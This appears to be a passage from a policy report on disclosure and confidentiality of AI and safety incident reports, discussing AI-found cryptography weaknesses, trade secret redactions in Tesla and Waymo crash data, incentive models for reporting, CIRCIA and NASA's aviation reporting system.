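Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting channels and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three channels allowed anonymous reports. Researchers who found a flaw affecting several companies had to fill in a different form for each. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI, which they presented in June 2026, to send one report to many recipients.

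Reporters using FLARE-AI first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Even holding such material is a crime in most countries, so the system doesn't accept reports involving it and sends those reporters to the proper authorities. Other reporters have as few as six required fields to fill in. The system then produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can download or send to a selection of developers, security agencies and incident databases.

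FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports, which answers part of the objection to the Cyber Resilience Act. But this leaves recipients to spot when several people have reported the same flaw.

The evidence for the design is early. The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025, and some of the security researchers among them used prototypes to report real flaws they had found. They identified confusing terms and places where the form needed an "unknown" option, and the team fixed these. The team has not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. FLARE-AI also doesn't prepare submissions for regulators such as the AI Office, so it isn't a way to comply with the reporting laws.

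In a September 2026 paper, Pustozerova and colleagues concentrate on what happens before anyone files a report. They want companies to keep detailed, unalterable records of what an agent did, because investigators may need them to reconstruct an attack. But they distinguish this stored evidence from what the company discloses. A company might keep a complete log and send the authority only a few categories of information from it.

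One paper warns that if the law required detailed public reports, an attacker might break into a company's agent purely to force the company to publish its secrets. The paper suggests varying the level of detail depending on whether a report is for the public, for people trying to reproduce the incident, or for a court. It also suggests using standard categories instead of free text where possible, since a narrative can reveal more than its writer intends. The paper draws on 23 experts, but it doesn't test the scheme or settle how much detail each reader should get.

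### The cryptography findings of December 2026

While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages private and confirms who sent them, that protects the internet. In late 2026 the companies had to decide how to disclose these weaknesses, which no maker could patch. The discoveries had harmed nobody, so they would not have been reportable incidents under the state laws, but the companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to publish and when.

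On December 2, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On December 5, the two companies confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and don't affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

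Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or give exact dates for the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. As in coordinated disclosure, they reported the flaws privately before announcing them, but to the government rather than to a maker. Nobody owns a mathematical method or can issue a fix for it, so everyone who relies on it has to switch to another. They are unlikely to hurry unless they know there is a problem, which is a good reason to announce it long before everyone has switched.

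The companies kept the method secret because of the danger to systems in use. Anthropic has published cryptographic weaknesses that posed no such danger. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected any production system. On November 30, the company published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. That research was separate from the December findings.

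Withholding the algorithms' names is harder to assess. Project Zero can name a product safely because everyone assumes that software has flaws, but cryptographers may have trusted an algorithm for decades. Skilled attackers who learned that it had a weakness would know that a search was worth their time. Defenders also lose less than usual from not knowing the name, since the advice is to move to the post-quantum standards anyway, though without it they can't decide which systems to move first.

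Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the silence let rumours spread, and that panic could push organisations into rushed upgrades, which cost more and can take important systems offline. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. He also asks whether the NSA, which both breaks and protects codes, already knew of the weaknesses. Experts raised a similar concern about the Cyber Resilience Act.

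The secret may not have been well kept either. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance told operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use. Soghoian recounts that Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, used the guidance to infer which family of algorithms might be affected. Valsorda may be wrong, but a warning precise enough to act on will often give experts a clue about the flaw. Agencies that warn developers about AI incidents should expect the same.

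*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use, particularly while people need time to assess and repair them. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few AI laboratories. She has a commercial interest in the field as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest, though, and Google Project Zero makes a similar one about software, where attackers regularly find the same flaws as defenders.

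The US government has gone further than she recommends. Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the NSA told the laboratories to stop their AI research on encryption. Soghoian, citing Reuters, adds that the agency has proposed security clearances for future work and a "first look" at the findings. If Goldwasser is right, such rules would delay American defenders without stopping anyone abroad.

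### Secrecy with and without an end date

Security researchers who agree to keep a flaw secret usually know when the secrecy will end. CERT/CC allows 45 days and Project Zero 90, and the attorney general's first delay under the SEC's rule lasts at most 30. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't limit how many days a national team can withhold a notice from other countries, but the team must say when it expects to send it. Each arrangement also limits what is kept secret. Usually the method stays private, but the public learns early that the problem exists, or at least some of the people at risk hear about it.

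The public-records exemptions in California, New York and Illinois cover the whole report and have no expiry date. If Cal OES received a report in 2027 about a flaw that everyone had patched by 2028, in 2040 it could still refuse to release even the date of the incident. The EU's rules on access to documents are closer to how security researchers disclose flaws, because an exception lasts only as long as the content justifies it.

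A fixed expiry date could be dangerous for AI, since an input from a 2027 report might still work on downloaded models years later. The December cryptography case raises a similar problem. Anthropic and OpenAI gave no date for publishing their methods, and publication might still be unsafe even after a complete switch to new algorithms. If the weakness affects encryption, and not only digital signatures, attackers could still try to read old messages they had recorded.

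But this is an argument for keeping particular passages secret for longer, as Project Zero did with processor flaws that took months to address. It needed such exceptions in fewer than 1% of cases. An agency could review each report after a set period, release what had become harmless and give a reason for anything it still withheld. The review would take minutes for most state reports.

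## Trade secret claims over incident data

Trade secret claims can justify withholding parts of an incident report for much longer than security concerns, which usually weaken once the flaw is fixed. The law protects a trade secret for as long as it stays secret and keeps its value. Officials also have difficulty judging what a competitor would find useful, so they rely heavily on the reporting company's account. US crash reports offer the best evidence of how companies use that advantage. Since 2021, companies that make or run driverless cars and driver-assistance systems have had to report crashes to the federal government, which publishes most of the data but lets companies claim some of it as confidential.

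### The legal tests

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act covers almost any business, financial or technical information that meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have actual or potential economic value because people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. Most US states have similar laws.

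The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has three conditions:

- the information is secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information don't generally know it or have ready access to it;
- it has commercial value because it is secret;
- the person who lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

Under the Directive, a collection can be secret even if every item in it is public, as long as people in the field don't know exactly how the items fit together.

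Suppose an AI assistant in a hospital recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug. The developer built a filter to catch such errors, but it fails, and four patients suffer serious harm. A full incident report might contain all of the following:

| Content of the report | Trade secret? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model's design | Usually | A rival could copy it, unless the developer has already published it |
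| The training data | Often, as a collection | The texts may be public, but the selection and mixture may not be |
| The filter's settings | Usually, while in use | They may reflect months of testing that a rival could skip |
| The number of patients harmed | Almost never | The hospital and the patients know it, and a rival can't build anything with it |
| The fact that the filter failed | Rarely | Every developer already knows that filters can fail |

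The developer might lose customers if the public heard about the four patients, but a trade secret gets its value from what a competitor could do with the information, and this loss would not come from a competitor using it. If losses from bad publicity counted, the companies with the worst accidents would have the strongest claims to secrecy. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983), a case about records of medical device trials, a federal appeals court in Washington held that competitive harm means harm from rivals using a company's proprietary information and does not include embarrassing publicity.

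It is harder to decide what counts as a trade secret when a report explains the cause. If the developer had tried three ways of training the filter and found that two made it worse, a rival could save months by reading about them. Knowledge of what doesn't work can be a trade secret, so a root cause analysis may qualify even though the fact of the failure does not. Under the EU Directive's wording, a developer could also argue that an accident has "commercial value" to it because nobody has heard about it. This argument stretches the Directive beyond its purpose of protecting know-how and innovation, but the text doesn't expressly rule it out.

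### When someone may reveal a trade secret

Article 5 of the Directive protects some people who reveal genuine trade secrets. A court must dismiss a company's claim against someone who acquired, used or disclosed the secret:

- to exercise freedom of expression and information, including the freedom of the press;
- to reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, if the person acted to protect the general public interest;
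- as a worker telling a workers' representative, where the representative needed the information to do the job;
- to protect a legitimate interest that EU or national law recognises.

An engineer who gave a newspaper the hospital report to show that the developer knew about the faulty filter and kept selling the product could rely on the exception for wrongdoing, and the newspaper could rely on press freedom. American law is narrower, protecting people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. It has no equivalent exception for journalists, who would have to rely on the First Amendment.

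The Directive also does not affect laws that require or allow public authorities to release information they hold. If someone requested the hospital report under the EU's rules on access to documents, the European Commission would therefore still have to answer, and couldn't refuse merely because the Directive protects trade secrets.

### Exemption 4 and the Argus Leader case

Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets US federal agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential "commercial or financial information" that they obtained from others, including companies that report to them. Most disputes are about whether the information is confidential.

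For decades, courts usually asked whether release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), in which a grocery trade group fought a newspaper's request to the Department of Agriculture for the amount each store received in food stamp payments. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether that assurance is required.

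The ruling made secrecy easier, since a company that has always kept its accident figures private no longer has to prove that releasing them would cause substantial competitive harm. But a 2016 amendment to the Act still requires the agency to foresee some harm to an interest that the exemption protects, and lower courts have disagreed about how much it must show. If the agency shows enough, the judge does not weigh that harm against the public's interest in the information. EU law does require such weighing for commercial interests.

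### The crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, used the Argus Leader ruling to limit secrecy in advance. Its Standing General Order requires named companies to report certain crashes on public roads if an automated system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. It covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays attentive.

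Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), companies may claim confidentiality for only three fields on the report form:

- the version of the automated system;
- whether the car was within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which its maker designed the system to work;
- the narrative, a written account of the crash.

NHTSA publishes nearly everything else, apart from personal details. It reasons that the police and existing crash databases already make this kind of information widely available, and it expressly gives companies no assurance of confidentiality. A company that wanted to hide its car's speed would therefore struggle to meet either condition in Argus Leader.

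A company makes a claim in four steps:

1. It ticks a box beside each field that it wants to keep confidential.
2. The online form blanks out the version or the operating conditions automatically. In the narrative, the company must put brackets around the specific words it considers confidential.
3. It emails NHTSA's lawyers a letter justifying the claim, a certificate, and both a full and a redacted copy of the report.
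4. NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid.

NHTSA tells companies to keep their confidentiality claims narrow. But according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency withholds the passages a company claims are confidential until its chief counsel rules on the claim, and the Order sets no deadline for that ruling. A company faces a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each late, incomplete or untruthful report, but the Order lists no separate penalty for marking too much as confidential.

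Anyone who wants the hidden text can file a freedom-of-information request and sue if NHTSA refuses. The agency must justify its refusal in court. Requesters can win. Wolfe's *Highway safety agency with dubious record in public information lawsuits* describes a researcher who successfully sued for the data behind NHTSA's statement that Tesla's crash rates fell after the company added Autosteer.

NHTSA changed the Order in 2025 but left the confidentiality rule largely alone. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, many of which previously required a report within one day and an update within ten. Automated-driving crashes with only minor damage may fall below a new $1,000 threshold, and companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because a car was towed. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) shows that several companies had already claimed confidentiality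 for the same three fields by May 2022, when the agency had received reports of 392 driver-assistance crashes. In 2026 the agency sought approval to keep collecting the reports for three more years (*Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*).

### How much companies hide

Tesla has withheld 99.9% of the narratives in its driver-assistance reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota have withheld almost none, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Electrek, an electric-car news site that openly criticises Tesla's secrecy, did this analysis itself. Tesla also withholds the software version and operating conditions in nearly all of its reports. Because Tesla files about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports, most of the narratives in the data set are withheld.

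Until spring 2026, Tesla did the same with its small fleet of robotaxis in Texas. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro published detailed accounts of their crashes while Tesla published none.

The Washington Post sued in 2024 for more data on Tesla's driver-assistance crashes. Tesla told the court that competitors could use the information to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, The Drive reported. In 2026 a federal judge largely agreed, Mealey's reported that April in *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge found that the version data and the narratives were confidential because their release would cause competitive harm, but that NHTSA had not shown what harm releasing the data on operating conditions would cause.

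Within about a month, Tesla refiled its robotaxi reports without the confidentiality claims it had defended, which made all 17 narratives public, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. The change seems to have lasted, since The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces the public account of a September 2026 crash in Dallas, in which a robotaxi hit a pothole near roadworks and a passenger reportedly sought medical care. But the driver-assistance narratives were still secret in October.

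### What the redacted data could show

Even without the narratives, researchers could count crashes and see when they happened, in which city, at what speed and how severe the injuries were. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) took its count from Tesla's redacted robotaxi reports. EVXL estimated that the robotaxis crashed about four times as often as ordinary Tesla drivers, using Tesla's benchmark of one minor collision per 229,000 miles.

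Calculating a crash rate requires mileage data from another source, because companies don't have to give NHTSA their mileage or fleet size. NHTSA also warns that a company whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns about more of them. Tesla's large share of the reports is therefore weak evidence that its systems are more dangerous than other companies'.

The remaining fields could also connect a report to a particular accident. Electrek converts the time in each report to local time, then looks for a fatal crash in the same city and month that involved the same kind of car. By mid-October 2026 it had matched reports to nine fatal crashes that the police or press had described without mentioning driver assistance. In one, a truck hit a Tesla stopped in a motorway lane in Florida, and troopers couldn't explain why the car had stopped. The federal report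 shows that driver assistance was on and the car's speed was zero.

The public data doesn't show why the car stopped. Tesla withheld the narrative, which might explain it, and the software version, which would let researchers look for the same failure in other cars. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that Tesla also redacted the reason in a second fatal crash involving a stationary car, and that a Dutch file on the system is sealed too.

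Tesla's later release of the robotaxi narratives gives a rare chance to see what the redactions had hidden. In six of the 17 crashes, another road user hit a stopped Tesla. In five others, the automated system drove or reversed into a stationary object, such as a chain across a car park entrance, a trailer hitch or a wooden pole. A reader of the redacted data could have guessed some of this from the speeds and the objects involved, but a crash rate alone could not show whether a Tesla had hit something or been hit.

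The redactions had also concealed human errors. In two cases, a remote operator took control of a robotaxi that needed help, then drove it into a metal fence or a construction barricade. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* also describes these crashes. The public data recorded that the automated system had been on, so researchers and engineers studying the crashes would probably have blamed the software for a person's mistake.

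Some crashes may never reach the data set, whether or not a company claims secrecy. A company has to report only crashes it has notice of, and Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that this rewards companies for not looking for crashes. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise system from a social media post two weeks later, and of another from federal investigators after a month. Ford received data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed that programme to detect crashes. Consumer Reports wants companies that can monitor their vehicles to be required to identify crashes.

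### Waymo's suit against California

A company can also go to court to stop an agency from releasing its information. In 2021 someone asked the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for Waymo's application to deploy driverless cars on public streets. The DMV let Waymo black out its trade secrets, and the requester challenged some of the redactions. Waymo withdrew a few of the redactions, but the DMV said it would release the whole application unless a court ordered it not to.

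Waymo sued in January 2022 to protect material that included its emergency procedures and, according to Techwire, descriptions of crashes. The material was part of a permit application, so the case did not concern mandatory crash reports. The Sacramento County Superior Court's *Order to Show Cause Re* (2022) tentatively granted Waymo a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks release while a case continues. The judge thought Waymo's chances of winning the full case were "very high" because it had supplied detailed statements about why each redaction was necessary. Daily Journal's *Waymo trade secrets to remain protected, judge rules* (2022) confirmed the outcome the next day. No later judgment in the case appears to be public.

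The ruling is weak evidence that crash descriptions are trade secrets, because nobody argued against Waymo. The DMV did not oppose the injunction, and the anonymous requester never appeared. Under California law, a company can't use its trade secret privilege to conceal fraud or cause injustice. No one in the case had a reason to look for evidence of either, and the judge saw none.

An AI developer could be in Waymo's position if a state without SB 53's blanket exemption received its incident report. The developer would have lawyers and a strong interest in the result, while the agency would have little to gain from a long lawsuit. Someone who requested the report might not be able to afford to litigate.

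### Could a rival copy anything?

Tesla makes the industry's case in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter to NHTSA about follow-up data on eight reported crashes. Tesla argues that releasing the files would reveal details of its software, what its cars record and transmit, and how it investigates incidents. These are plausible trade secrets, since a rival that saw which sensor readings Tesla saves before a crash could learn something about how the system works. The equivalent in AI would be the logs and monitoring data behind a root cause analysis.

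The trade secret argument is harder to apply to a paragraph about a truck driving into a stopped car. One such paragraph reveals almost nothing about design, but a rival with thousands of them, sorted by software version, might learn which updates had worked and which problems Tesla still couldn't solve. This is the best argument for Tesla's position. The openness of GM or Ford may not settle the matter, because they file far fewer reports and a rival would learn less from theirs.

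A company may object that rivals could use crash narratives to judge how well its system works, but the public, including buyers and safety researchers, would want to study trends in them for the same reason. Since Exemption 4 doesn't let a judge weigh the public's interest against the company's, lawmakers or regulators have to do so when they design the reporting form. For example, NHTSA could publish the narratives and let companies keep only the system version confidential, which would make it harder for a rival to compare one update with the next.

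Critics complain that companies mark too much information as confidential. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, told Congress in 2023 that the redactions might go beyond confidential business information, according to Torque News. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection but argues that the facts of a crash on a public road rarely do. Tesla's robotaxi crash narratives support the critics. Tesla had redacted all 17 in full, although NHTSA asks companies to bracket specific words, and many turned out to contain nothing more sensitive than a car's movements on a public street. Tesla's redactions also extend beyond crash reports. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of Tesla's reply to 21 NHTSA questions about whether its new Cybercab meets federal safety standards contained no information.

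Critics also complain that nobody checks the claims, which is only partly right. A judge reviewed Tesla's trade secret claims over its driver-assistance data and accepted most of them, but only after a newspaper had spent about two years in court. The robotaxi narratives stayed hidden for most of a year and became public because Tesla withdrew its claims, not because NHTSA rejected them.

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, a July 2025 article on the Oxford Business Law Blog, the Maltese lawyer Gauci argues that Europe's AI Act has a similar weakness. He thinks Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule, lets companies delay regulators merely by asserting that something is a trade secret. His concern is mainly with what regulators can see, and it applies less to companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice, which doesn't let them cut trade secrets from the incident reports they send to the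 AI Office. But his proposed remedies would also help with decisions about what other people may see.

The first is to take the final decision away from the company. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a credit-scoring firm cited trade secrecy in refusing to explain an automated decision to the person it had scored. The EU's Court of Justice held that a regulator or court must weigh the interests in each case and decide whether the secret deserves protection. The case concerned data protection law, so it doesn't directly govern incident reports, but the reasoning would fit them.

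For weighing disclosure against secrecy, Gauci points to a 2024 decision of Germany's Federal Court of Justice about trade secrets in a competition investigation. The court asked whether disclosure was suitable, necessary and appropriate. Suppose the AI Office wanted to tell other developers why the hospital filter had failed. Disclosure would be suitable if it could help them find the same fault in their own filters. It would be necessary only if a less revealing account wouldn't work as well, so the Office would have to leave out the exact settings if the other developers could do without them. It would be appropriate if the benefit to future patients outweighed the remaining harm to the developer. Publishing the number of patients harmed would easily pass this test, because it would reveal none of the developer's secrets.

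Gauci would also give companies 30 days to justify a claim of confidentiality. If they failed, the regulator would automatically get access to the material in a secure setting. An agency could use a similar deadline for public release, with an exception for passages that might help an attacker. Under that rule, Tesla would have had about a month to justify its trade secret claim over its account of a pickup truck rolling into the back of a robotaxi at a stop sign.

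## Whether confidentiality makes companies report more

The candour argument could justify withholding the number of people an AI system has injured, even though security and trade secrecy are not good reasons to do so. According to this argument, companies choose how much to report even when the law requires a report, and honest reporting harms them less when it is kept confidential. If so, a regulator that promises confidentiality should receive more and franker reports than one that publishes them.

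### How much choice a mandate leaves

A regulator can't easily check how hard a developer looked for incidents, or whether the developer correctly decided that an event fell outside the legal definition. The state laws give developers even more discretion over what a report contains, since a few sentences are enough to comply.

Employees limit this choice. The Illinois General Assembly's act lets staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents go to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer broke the law, and it bars the employer from punishing them for it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and generally share what it receives with officers and directors every quarter. A manager who wanted to hide the stolen-model case would have to trust everyone who knew about the unread alert to stay silent.

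Many incidents go unreported because staff don't think they need to report them, rather than because they want to conceal them. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), by the inspector general of the US health department, found that staff reports to hospitals' own systems had captured about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. In about 61% of all the events, staff had not thought the event was reportable. These systems were internal, so fear of publicity can't explain much of the gap. Clearer definitions and better monitoring might produce more AI incident reports than confidentiality would.

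### What publicity costs

A company may lose customers and investors or face lawsuits if an incident becomes public, but the harm may be greater if it hides the incident and the public finds out anyway. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% for the disclosed attacks and 3.6% for the withheld ones. Companies seem to have withheld the more severe attacks, so concealment probably explains only part of the difference.

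Openness can even reduce some costs. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that the monthly rate of lawsuits then fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims may have been falling elsewhere too. The hospitals also told patients rather than the press, and compensated some of those patients. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that a company always loses by admitting a mistake.

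### When concealment pays

A simple calculation shows when secrecy would change a company's decision. Let q be the chance that a report becomes public once the company files it, and L the company's loss if that happens. Let p be the chance that someone discovers a concealed incident, and F the fine for concealing it. A company that cares only about money will report if

qL < pF

Suppose a company would lose $50 million if its report became public, and has a 10% chance of being fined $1 million if it doesn't report. The expected fine is $100,000, which is 0.2% of $50 million, so the company will report only if the chance of publication is below 1 in 500. No agency can promise that, because someone could leak the report or obtain it in a lawsuit.

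This version makes the case for secrecy look overwhelming, but it assumes that a company caught hiding an incident pays only the fine. The public would usually learn about the incident too, so the company would also lose the $50 million:

qL < p(F + L)

The expected cost of concealment is now $5.1 million, so the company will report if the chance of publication is below 10.2%. As a rough rule, when the fine is tiny compared with the loss, a company reports if its report is less likely to be published than its silence is to be discovered. If exposure after concealment cost five times as much as an honest disclosure, roughly the ratio in the share-price study, the threshold would rise to about 50%.

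The penalties are small. California Business and Professions Code *§ 22757.15* (2025) allows fines of up to $1 million per violation and, unlike the New York and Illinois laws, sets no higher maximum for repeat offences. Only large frontier developers face these fines. An earlier version of SB 53 would have allowed $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% would be $300 million.

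The table keeps L at $50 million and p at 10%, and shows how likely publication can be before the company prefers not to report.

| Fine | Highest tolerable chance of publication if concealment risks only the fine | The same if exposed concealment also costs $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California's maximum; New York's and Illinois's for a first violation) | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| $3 million (New York's and Illinois's maximum for later violations) | 0.6% | 10.6% |
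| $10 million (California's earlier draft) | 2% | 12% |
| $300 million (3% of $10 billion, under the EU's rule) | 60% | 70% |

These are maximum fines, and a court or regulator could impose much less. In the last column, tripling the fine from $1 million to $3 million barely changes the threshold, but doubling the chance of discovery to 20% would double it. So a state that can't raise its fines could still get more reports by protecting whistleblowers or checking companies' logs.

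By the same calculation, if the agency published every report in full, this company would prefer to report only if the fine exceeded $450 million. But it would still report if the agency were certain to publish a short version, as long as that version cost the company less than $5.1 million and the rest stayed secret. A version that gave the date of the incident and the number of people injured, but not the company's name, might well cost less than that.

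All the inputs here are invented, and real companies don't decide only by expected cost. Some will report because the law requires it, or because they want the regulator's trust. A company may also badly misjudge its chance of being caught.

### Protections that secrecy does not provide

A company's incentive to report also depends on what the regulator might do with the report. Illinois fines large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, which must cover how they protect unreleased model weights. Incident reports there go directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for those fines. In the stolen-model case, an honest account of the unread alert could therefore become evidence against the company that wrote it.

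If the company expected an investigation costing $6 million, concealing the incident would cost it an expected $5.7 million, or 10% of the fine, the loss and the investigation combined. Because that is less than $6 million, the company would stay silent even if the report were certain to remain secret. Only a use limitation would remove that deterrent.

Other protections deal with lawsuits. Immunity from suit can stop people from suing a company for filing a report or, more broadly, for the incident itself. A rule on evidence can keep the report out of court while letting injured people use the company's original logs and emails. If legal privilege is preserved, a company can give the regulator its lawyers' analysis and still withhold it from people who sue. A statement that filing is not an admission of fault protects the company less, because a court could still treat the facts in the report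 as evidence.

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) combines most of these protections. It will require many companies in sectors such as energy and healthcare to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* sets out how officials may use the reports:

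- Federal, state and local governments may not regulate or punish the company using information that they obtained solely from its report. The ban does not apply to a government body that expressly accepts reports to CISA as a way of meeting its own reporting rules.
- Nobody may sue a company merely for submitting a required report. Customers can still sue over the cyber incident.
- Courts and regulators may not use the report, or drafts that the company wrote solely to prepare it, as evidence. Other records remain available to people who sue.
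- Filing the report does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection.

CIRCIA also exempts the reports from federal, state and local public-records laws. But CISA must quickly use them to warn others about continuing threats, without naming the victim. If a company doesn't report, CISA can subpoena the information and pass the answers to regulators or prosecutors, so the company risks losing the ban on regulatory use.

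Nobody can yet measure whether this combination works. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and the White House was still reviewing the rule on November 10, 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the draft final text was not public, so it was unclear how far CISA had changed its proposal.

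The AI laws offer few of CIRCIA's protections:

| Protection | CIRCIA | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using the report to regulate or punish the company | Yes, with exceptions | No such clause | No such clause |
| Immunity from suits over the filing itself | Yes | No such clause | No such clause |
| Ban on using the report as evidence | Yes | No such clause | No such clause |
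| Preserved legal privilege | Yes | No such clause | No such clause |
| Filing is no admission of fault | No express clause | No such clause | A Commission statement, not part of the Act |

New York's act preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, according to IRMI. That helps the company defend itself but doesn't keep its report out of court. act legal compares the Commission's statement to its approach to data breaches, where notifying a regulator does not automatically lead to a penalty.

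The states have therefore kept reports from the public while leaving them available to prosecutors and to people who sue. This would be an odd choice if candour were the main aim, because a company's lawyers may worry more about an enforcement action than about a newspaper story. Businesses value protection from regulators. Under a 2015 law in the U.S. Code, state and local governments may not use shared cyber threat information to regulate companies' lawful activity. *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026) reports that business groups asked Congress to renew that law for another ten years.

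Copying CIRCIA into AI law would have a serious drawback. A company that reports a cyberattack is usually the victim of a crime, but an AI developer may have caused the harm it reports. A broad use limitation could protect a developer that ignored repeated warnings. The word "solely" in CIRCIA reduces this risk, since a regulator can still act on facts it learns from a whistleblower or its own inspection. A state could also exclude deliberate violations, as aviation regulators do.

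### NASA's reporting system

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop near Washington, D.C., after the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning anyone else, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

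The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, responded with a reporting programme. It asked NASA, the space agency, to run it because the FAA saw that its own enforcement role would discourage people from trusting it, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. It is voluntary and works as follows:

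1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA an account of a safety problem.
2. A NASA analyst removes details that could identify the person but keeps the facts of the incident.
3. If the report suggests a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix it.
4. NASA puts selected accounts in a public database.

The FAA may not use the reports in enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in another way, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will waive the fine or licence suspension under certain conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime or an accident, according to Shackelford's *FAA updates aviation safety reporting program*, a law firm's summary. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years, according to CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting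 Program*. The original immunity was broader. In the late 1970s the FAA concluded that blanket immunity was preventing it from enforcing its rules properly, but its attempt to change the policy angered pilots.

The system received 1,464 reports in its first three months, according to NASA's Billings, and now usually receives more than 10,000 a month. The early reports led to 130 alerts. Of the 108 alerts that drew a response, 70 had led to action.

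The growth in aviation reports is weaker evidence than it seems that confidentiality encourages reporting. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 request to keep collecting the reports, NASA expected about 126,000 a year, 107,100 of them through airlines that had already collected them. Much of the increase may therefore come from airlines' own reporting programmes and easier electronic transfer. NASA also warns that the several thousand reports of altitude errors it receives each year could represent more than half of all such errors or only a small fraction, so nobody can calculate from them how candid pilots were.

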